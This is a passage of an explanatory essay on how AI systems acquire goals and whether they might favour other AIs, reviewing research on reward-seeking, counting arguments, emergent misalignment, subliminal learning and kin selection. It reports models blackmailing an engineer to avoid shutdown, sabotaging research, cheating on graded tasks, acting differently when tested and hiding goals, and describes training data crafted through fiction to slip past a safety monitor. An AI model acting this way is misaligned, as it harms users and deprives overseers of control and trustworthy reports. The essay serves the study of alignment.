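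| Developers' intentions | The AI understands what they meant and adopts it | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some rules are easier to enforce than others | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | Any other aim costs points, often enough to matter | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies | Something easy to learn goes along with reward in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | The AI absorbs ideas from its reading, or reasons its way to them | 50% | 90% | 50% |

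The specification can conflict with the developers' intentions because any long document, like a legal code, has consequences that its writers didn't foresee. An AI clever enough to do research could probably tell what its developers meant, but it could understand their intentions without sharing them, and hundreds of employees may not all intend the same thing. The specification also has a more direct influence than the developers' intentions do, because the graders read it.

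Training would produce a distorted version if it enforced some rules better than others. Graders can easily check whether the AI finished a task, but often can't check whether it was honest. An AI under pressure to finish tasks might therefore settle on a loose reading of "always be honest" that allows technically true but misleading statements. In another example from Kokotajlo, the specification tells Agent-3 to serve humanity's interests. If Agent-3 concluded that slower AI progress would be better for humanity, thinking about this would take time away from its tasks, so training would tend to push it towards whatever view was convenient for the company.

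The worked example gives the argument for expecting an AI to have reward as its goal. An AI that wants anything else will sometimes lose points by pursuing it, and training will then adjust the AI until it stops. Kokotajlo counters that this may happen too rarely to matter in a finite training run, and that few humans, apart from some drug addicts, are obsessed with their brain's reward signals. A safety team could also look for reward-seeking by setting traps in which breaking the specification earns a high reward.

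Proxies are things that happened to go along with reward during training. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 spent its early training on thousands of video games and came to like making scores go up. If someone later added a score counter to its office messaging software, it might neglect its work to raise the number. Some proxies, such as knowledge and resources, are useful for almost any task, so an AI might come to want them for their own sake. Omohundro and Bostrom expected an AI to want these things as means to other goals.

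Agent-3 might also combine several goals. It could weigh them against each other all the time, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. Or it could switch between them, pursuing reward unless the specification clearly forbids something, and then obeying the specification no matter what. All three forecasters thought that switching of some kind was at least 80% likely. Switching between reward and the specification would be hard to detect, because the AI would behave well where the rules are clearest, and those cases are also the easiest to test.

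The three forecasters considered the same hypothetical training process, but put the probability that the AI's goal would be reward at 50%, 5% and 20%. They differ partly because they disagree about how neural networks learn, and nobody can yet settle that by inspecting the training plan.

### Reflection after training

Larsen gave 90% to "something else", a category that includes goals an AI reaches by thinking. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has made a related objection that the behavioural selection model describes which patterns survive training but leaves out what a capable AI might do when it later reflects on its own goals. One of the model's developers has since agreed, and thinks reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

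Humans provide some evidence that an AI's goals may not be fully predictable from its training. Evolution gave humans drives for food, status and sex, but evolution alone can't explain why someone becomes a Trotskyist or a vegan. Those motives come from arguments, books and other people. AIs could develop motives in similar ways if they have lasting memories, exchange ideas with their copies or gain some control over their own further training.

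Dung's argument that an AI would see no reason to change its goal doesn't apply to an AI that follows explicit rules but otherwise chases reward, because such an AI has no single goal to protect. If it reads its own records and notices the inconsistency, it might conclude that it really cares about the rules and has been careless, or that the rules were only ever an obstacle. If neither conclusion came up in training, we can't tell from its reward history which one it will reach.

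Kokotajlo makes a similar point about students. Two friends with much the same background and values can disagree strongly about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class, and either might have answered differently after watching a different film the night before. He expects that some advanced AIs will likewise have consistent goals in situations like those they trained on, and will act competently but unpredictably elsewhere.

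An AI's reflection depends partly on circumstances after training ends, and the developers may have no record of them. This weakens forecasts based on training, but training still matters because it supplies the concerns and habits that the AI reflects on.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion from the barn example. If very many motives would produce good behaviour in training, a much smarter AI could end up pursuing almost anything, and few of the possibilities would be good for people. Their main example is evolution, which "trained" humans only to leave descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as they can. When sperm banks made it possible for a man to have hundreds, men didn't rush to donate.

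Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll asking people whether they would accept an offer in which, for one dollar, a million children born the following year would each carry one of their chromosomes. By evolution's standard, this would be a greater success than any ancestor could have achieved, but about 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents weren't a representative sample and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

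This kind of reasoning is called a counting argument. Its general form in *counting arguments in ai safety* is that when we draw from a space containing many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For AI goals, the conclusion depends on whether training provides such a reason.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think we can learn about an AI's goals from its training. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued that schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later, might be likely because an AI could scheme in the service of almost any goal, whereas a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific one. Belrose and Pope parody this argument by applying it to a network that researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100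 million possible problems. The number of rules that give the right answers to those 992 problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly everything else. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should have memorised the examples and failed on new problems, but it learned to add.

Networks can represent the bad rules. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples, they got networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on the rest. Some of these were close to the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every rule, or every goal, as equally likely. They point out that if we can divide up the possibilities however we like, we can give any event a 50% chance because it either happens or doesn't.

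Defenders of the counting argument say it doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. They can weight each goal by how readily training produces it, and they still expect the unwanted goals to outweigh the wanted ones. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the weights, and much less on the number of goals. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, "about 60%" is a very good estimate of its chance of landing heads, even though there are infinitely many wrong estimates.

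Another small experiment gives some idea of the weights. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and ignored the coin when they later moved it. But when they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. A huge number of strange rules would have fitted those episodes too, so training must have favoured simple ones.

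"Run right" is also a simple rule, though, and the agent learned it when nothing in the training counted against it. A bias towards simplicity leads to the intended goal only if the training data rule out the simple alternatives. That was easy with a coin, because the experimenters knew where it was. For honesty, a simple alternative is "say what the grader will believe". To rule it out, developers need training episodes in which the grader can tell honest answers from merely believable ones, and on hard questions it often can't. The parody about addition is good evidence against counting possibilities without weighing them, but weaker evidence that training will instil the right goals, because its new problems were of the same kind as the old ones and developers can check any sum.

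Belrose and Pope also reject the counting argument's assumption that an AI has a "goal slot" that training could have filled with almost anything. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection can't favor one aim over the other where all the small black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope think there is no fact about what the frog really aims at beyond the regularities in what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard reached a similar conclusion about the mouse and the cheese.

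If Belrose and Pope are right, we should ask how the AI would behave in various situations instead of which internal goal it has. That is still a difficult question. A frog in a laboratory full of floating black pellets may go hungry however we describe its aim. They list the behaviour of AIs in unfamiliar situations among the major open questions.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that they offer no theory that data could refute. That seems fair for claims about superintelligence, which nobody can yet observe. But developers can test the more modest claim that a model trained to behave well may not do so in a new kind of situation.

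### How well design has predicted behaviour

Anthropic ran such a test after finding that models from several companies would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

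They first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell, but only to 15%. They then trained the model on new transcripts in which the AI also discussed its values and explained why it was refusing. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a data set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%. The AI did the right thing in every transcript in both experiments, so the good behaviour alone didn't determine what the model learned.

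The most efficient data set was quite unlike the test. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the AI replies thoughtfully in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. The model did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) as it had after training on 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resisted temptation, and it did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the replies mattered greatly. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to match the constitution more closely, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

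Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are some of the best evidence for Bostrom's first ground for prediction, design competence. Anthropic wrote down the character it wanted, trained for it, and saw the effects in situations the training hadn't described. But Kutasov and colleagues called several of the results surprising, and found them by trying many versions of the data. They could influence the model's behavior in new situations, but had to test it to find out which training would work. The reasons they taught were also the explanations the model gave to users, with its private reasoning switched off, so the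 experiments don't show whether its motives changed along with its explanations.

A model's score on the blackmail test can be misleading about how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling that test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models trained in broader ways.

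Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AIs had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less about its motives from what it writes.

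Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training carried over badly. But their successes came from experiments on older models, mostly with fictional dilemmas, so Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what developers can now expect when they try to give a model a character.

Newer tests give similar grounds for caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, so even developers who examine their data may not foresee its effect. One promising method is to teach a model what its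 specification says before the rest of its alignment training, which improves how the model generalises from that training, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings for each one.

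Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, rather than accidental rewards for similar behavior or a bad lesson drawn from training on other tasks. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so Claude had little to guide it when acting as an agent with access to a company's email. In their view, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect of AIs in such stories. When they replaced the name Claude in the research sabotage scenario with randomly chosen names, the model misbehaved considerably more often.

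## What does an AI inherit from human writing and from other models?

If Claude resorted to blackmail because AIs in stories do such things, it inherited the behaviour from human writing. Models also learn from text that other models wrote. To forecast a model's goals from what it inherited, as Bostrom proposed, we need to know which parts of this writing it will act on.

### The evidence that an assistant is a character

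Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is one of many characters a network can play, and some of their evidence comes from cases where a model wrote as if it were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to reward an assistant for claiming to have a body, so it probably picked up the habit from people's writing. In a shorter account of the idea, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic calls human-like behaviour the default and says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

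A model can also play characters that aren't human. Marks and colleagues wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But paperclips are the standard example in writing about AIs that take over the world, so they are an obvious choice for a model playing an AI with a secret goal.

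Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks, in patterns of activity that appear when a network processes text about sarcastic or secretive people. Strengthening one of these patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Marks and colleagues warn that the patterns researchers can interpret may mostly be those left over from pre-training, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

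If the character view is right, we can reason about an AI's motives much as we reason about a person's. Someone who objects to helping with harmful requests would probably also object to being retrained to help with them. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They think an Assistant that believes people have forced it to do menial work might be resentful enough to sabotage its developer, whether or not the Assistant is conscious.

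On this view, an AI's attitude to other AIs would depend on the character it plays. An Assistant modelled on a considerate human professional has no particular reason to side with machines, but one modelled on Skynet might side with them, because Skynet leads an army of machines against people.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and wants nothing. On the opposite view, the network is an alien actor with its own goals, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off. One of their experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The model had to continue the user's message rather than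 reply as the Assistant, but it still wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the pre-trained network gave the two results about equal chances. So post-training had affected more than what the model writes as the Assistant, although Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which view is right.

The character view may also become less useful as training changes. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human examples, so a network can acquire goal-directed behaviour that it didn't inherit. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues pointed out that in the *AI 2027* scenario, large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the inherited character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their view becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but they thought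 it could.

### "We are" and "They are"

People tend to favour their own groups, and this shows in their writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested whether models had picked up this bias. They had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

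Of the 56 models that could continue the bare words "We are" and "They are", all but four were more positive about "we", and all but six were more negative about "they". Across all these models, Hu and colleagues found that the odds of a sentence being positive were 93% higher if it began with "We are" than if it began with "They are". For example, if a third of the "They are" sentences were positive, about half of the "We are" sentences would be.

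| Text | Higher odds that "We are" is positive | Higher odds that "They are" is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing from four collections used in pre-training | 68% | 70% |
| Models continuing the bare words | 93% | 115% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| Three older model families | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

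Models that developers had trained on human preferences were less biased in both directions than models that had only been pre-trained.

To test the effect of filtering, Hu and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, leaving out different sentences each time. Leaving out half of the sentences that praised "us" or criticised "them" made little difference. When they left out all of both kinds, the bias stayed at or below its level before fine-tuning, and the preference for "we" almost disappeared. This shows that a model can learn the bias from its training text, but they couldn't test whether filtering the original pre-training text would have prevented it, because training new models from scratch was too expensive. In a commentary on the study, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025)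 also thinks the models probably learned the bias from their training data.

The test doesn't show that models favour AIs. One GPT-2 model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", as a person would. The models had learned how groups write about themselves, and the same habit could favour humanity, a company or AIs, depending on which group the model writes as part of. The AI researcher Owain Evans has found what may be a case of loyalty to a company. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned possibly investing in Google or OpenAI.

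### Do stories about hostile AIs make AIs hostile?

A model acting as an AI can draw on everything it has read about AIs, including film plots about robot uprisings and researchers' warnings about deceptive machines. Some researchers suspect that these texts could help cause the behaviour they describe, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. In an early test published in January 2025, Anthropic found that training a model on documents that merely discussed reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating, made the model more likely to do it.

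Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pre-training data. They gave two others the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

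They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
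|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The added stories about bad AIs had little effect, and none on the second set. Random guessing would choose the misaligned option half the time, so even 51% doesn't show much hostility. Examples of good behaviour made a much larger difference, which carried over to situations the documents hadn't described. In many of these documents, the AI considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it. Tice and colleagues suspect that models learn more from this than from having no text about AI.

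All four models then went through the same post-training. When Tice and colleagues told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it. The tests were multiple-choice questions given to small models, and the post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning on hard tasks that leading developers use.

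Anthropic has made a stronger claim about the blackmail, attributing it to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that stories about admirable AIs reduce blackmail, but this doesn't prove that stories about evil AIs caused it. Removing text about AI from the training data would be a more direct test, but Tice and colleagues did that only with their small models. Even without that text, the model chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, perhaps because it had learned from stories about people that characters protect themselves.

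### How long an inherited motive lasts

Even if documents can give a model a motive, later training may remove it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. As with the red barn, the examples fitted either motive, but this time the model had already read about one of them. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

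Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after a few examples that favoured the charter.

Interviewing the models wouldn't have revealed the change, because the two trained on the charter explained and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, some models quoted the charter word for word in their private reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. The documents had taught the models what the charter said, but the later training had more influence on what they did. The researchers warn that leading companies may use the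 method differently, since most don't publish the details.

### When one bad habit changes the whole character

Small amounts of training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued that AIs should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from zero before the fine-tuning.

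Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London got the effect more often with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports than with insecure code. The new character isn't always evil. A model trained to use obsolete names for birds began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

Marks and colleagues explain these results by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the network starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning, 0.9% that it is careless and 0.1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that these characters would put an unrequested security hole in a program 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. For each insecure program in the training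 data, we multiply each character's probability by its rate, then rescale the three results to add up to 100%. After three programs, the probability is 0.5% for the well-meaning character, 36% for the careless one and 63% for the malicious one, which will also give bad medical advice.

If the user had asked for the security holes, perhaps to teach a class about them, all three characters would include them about equally often, so the probabilities would hardly change. Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, reported in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* that misalignment almost disappeared when the user requested insecure code and gave a reason. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating, but the idea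 does predict which changes to the data matter.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that, if researchers add a special penalty, training can produce a model that writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged. But the general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned more broadly, fits the training data better and is less easily disturbed. It also has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text, which suggests that pre-training has made it readily available.

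The effect could also help developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the hope that if one bad habit can make a model generally bad, a few good ones might make it generally good. The same essay discusses a case that fits the character view less well. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes another Anthropic model that also learned to cheat on coding tasks, but went on to attempt sabotage when the company used it for real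 safety research. So someone who knew that a model's training rewarded cheating would still have to guess how widely its behavior would worsen.

### Data that looks harmless

Developers screen training data for bad examples but may miss some that matter. Balcells Obeso and colleagues told a Claude model to write data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and make a small research model misaligned. Claude had unlimited attempts against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, so we can't infer from it how often such data gets through by accident.

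Screening training examples one at a time sometimes can't identify the harmful ones. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. They then added honest examples without the instruction until cheating examples made up a fifth of the data. With the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 16% of the time. Without it, the model's behaviour didn't change.

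Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If every example contains both the instruction and the cheating, training can link the cheating to the task, and the model learns nothing in particular about the instruction. Once honest examples of the same task are added, only the instruction predicts the cheating. A developer who checked only the bad examples would have found them almost harmless.

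### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also inherit traits from other models through text that has little to do with those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on the lists came to prefer owls too, though the lists contained nothing about animals. According to Anthropic, a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through written reasoning in which it behaves well.

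This works when both models started from the same or nearly the same initial weights. Fine-tuning a model on lists from an unrelated model generally has no such effect. If the meaning of the numbers carried the trait, any model should be able to pick it up, so the need for similar initial weights suggests that the signal is specific to the network.

A toy model with two weights shows why. Both weights start at 0. The model answers questions about numbers by adding the two weights, but only the second weight determines how much it likes owls. Researchers train one copy, the teacher, to like owls, which raises its second weight to 1. Its answers about numbers therefore change from 0 to 1. They then train a fresh copy, the student, to give the teacher's number answers. The two weights contribute equally to the sum, so training raises both by the same amount until each is 0.5. The student now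 likes owls half as much as the teacher does, without having seen any data about owls.

In a model with different starting weights, the weights for numbers might have nothing to do with owls, in which case copying the answers wouldn't transfer the preference. *Subliminal Learning* proves a more general result for models that share a starting point. If the teacher has changed only slightly from that starting point, one small training step towards imitating its output on any data will not move the student away from the teacher's trait and will usually move it closer.

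Companies often build several models from the same pre-trained network and use one model's output to train another, so an unnoticed trait could spread within a model family. The models might then act alike and appear loyal to each other, even if none cared about the others.

### Predicting the result from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how well a forecaster can predict misbehaviour from training data before the training happens. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets, some harmless and some containing misbehaviour, and used multiple-choice questions to test for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery or deception. The forecaster estimated how likely each data set was to make a particular model worse in a particular way. It can be scored by how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure became more common than to one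 in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

Leading language models that read a sample of the data did little better than guessing, and the best scored 65%. Models that forecast their own changes did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which one AI investigated the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common each failure usually was and how the model behaved beforehand. This forecaster scored 80% on models more capable than any it had learned from. The data set mattered more than the model or the kind of failure, and the most useful signal was how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour.

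These results suggest that inheritance makes an AI's goals somewhat predictable, because its motives will probably resemble ones that people have written about. But human writing contains nearly every motive people have had, including loyalty to almost any group, so knowing that a model learned from human writing doesn't tell us which motives will influence its behaviour. That can depend on a few hundred later training examples or on unnoticed traits inherited from another model. For now, forecasts from the training data can help us decide which models to test most carefully, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

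## Why would a machine favour its own kind?

A language model can pick up group loyalty from human writing. In people, evolution favoured this loyalty, and very slight cues can trigger it. If similar causes act on machines, AIs could come to favour their own kind whatever their training text contained. An AI that doesn't favour other machines might still side with them if an alliance would serve its goals.

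### Hamilton's rule

An animal that gives up food or safety for another will tend to leave fewer offspring, so any inherited tendency to do this should die out. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why it often doesn't. A tendency to help will spread if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, and for cousins it is 0.125.

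Suppose a bird gives food to its brother, and as a result it raises one chick fewer while the brother raises three more. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so the tendency to share spreads. If the brother raised only one more chick, *rb* would be 0.5 and the tendency would die out. For sharing with a cousin to spread, the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks.

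The rule works because, if a rare gene makes a bird share food, its brother has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene. On average, sharing produces one and a half copies of the gene for every copy it prevents. The bird doesn't need to know this or feel anything for its brother.

In the rule, *r* measures genetic similarity beyond the population's average. This answers the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn's objection that all members of a species share more than 99% of their genes, so the rule ought to make everyone altruistic towards everyone. If a fraction *p* of the population carries the gene, and the recipient carries it with probability *x*, then *r* = (*x* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). When 20% of birds have the gene, a helper's full sibling has it with probability 60%, so *r* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A stranger has it with probability 20%, so *r* = 0. An exact copy of the helper certainly has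 it, so *r* = 1.

On paper, two instances of the same model have a relatedness of 1, the highest possible, so under Hamilton's rule selection favours one helping the other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. But in a population of many different AIs, two picked at random have an average relatedness of 0, just like two birds picked at random from their population. Kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes, could therefore make an AI loyal to its copies or close relatives, but it gives no reason for loyalty to AIs in general.

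### What a reward has to depend on

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it among the other seven. Each robot inherited the 33 connection weights of its control network, and the robots that earned the most left the most descendants over 500 generations. The experimenters made some groups more closely related by cloning their members.

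The robot experiment covered 25 combinations of relatedness and cost. Sharing became common whenever relatedness (*r*) was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), and stayed rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the items, as expected by chance. The robots couldn't recognise their relatives or remember what others had done, so those in cloned groups shared with whoever was there. They had evolved altruism without a preference for kin. Cuckoos exploit a similar limitation in other birds, which will feed a chick in their nest even when it isn't theirs.

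When a cloned robot did well, selection copied its entire network, including whatever had made its clone help it. Reinforcement learning in language models instead strengthens the behaviour that led to a reward. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model, A and B, on separate programming tasks. A can stop to fix a bug for B, which lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5. If training rewards each copy for its own score, B's higher score strengthens what B did, which didn't include helping. A's lower score makes helping less likely, even though the two copies are identical.

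| How the developer gives credit | Change when A helps B | Effect on helping |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy gets its own score | −0.1 for A | Weakens |
| Each copy gets the sum of both scores | +0.4 for A | Strengthens |
| The developer keeps whichever model has the best total across its copies | +0.4 for the model | Favours models whose copies help |

Relatedness matters only if the training process credits the helper with a copy's success. A team reward does that directly, but it may not be enough to produce cooperation when agents can earn more alone. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena where a large token, which took at least two robots to push, earned a point for all ten robots in the group. A small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*,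 related robots evolved to push the large tokens together, while unrelated ones went for the small ones. When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots learned to cooperate.

Even when a team reward works, it doesn't show what the agents have learned. If every teammate in training is a copy, then "help copies", "help AIs" and "help whoever is on the team" all earn the same reward. Only the first two would be favouritism towards machines. Developers could separate these motives by putting people on some of the teams, and people who were useful teammates would then get the same help.

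### Returning favours

Animals also help others that may help them later, which is called direct reciprocity. A vampire bat that has fed well may regurgitate blood for one that found nothing, and may need the same favour a few nights later. In indirect reciprocity, a helper earns a good reputation and is rewarded by individuals other than the one it helped.

Reciprocity can be hard to evolve, though it seems a natural route to cooperation among machines. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots that gathered food and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot broke free five times faster if its partner came over and stayed, but the partner lost feeding time. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help about four times as often as they did when they couldn't see their partners. Robots that evolved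 among strangers learned to avoid stuck partners.

André and Nolfi then gave the unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations, reciprocity had still not evolved. The experimenters could breed it by rewarding robots for helping helpful partners and penalising them for helping others, which showed that it was possible. But a selfish robot needed at least 15 mutations to become an efficient reciprocator, and the intermediate versions did badly. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat. When the experimenters added about one efficient reciprocator to the population in each generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

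A language model doesn't have to develop reciprocity from random weights, since its training text includes many stories about people returning favours. It resembles the robots that André and Nolfi added to one of their experiments, which could already reciprocate. Whether the model keeps reciprocating may depend on later training. In another of their experiments, the robots started out helping everyone, and selection among unrelated partners quickly removed that behaviour.

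Reciprocity also goes to whoever can return the favour. An AI with this motive would help a useful person before a useless AI.

### Groups that mean nothing

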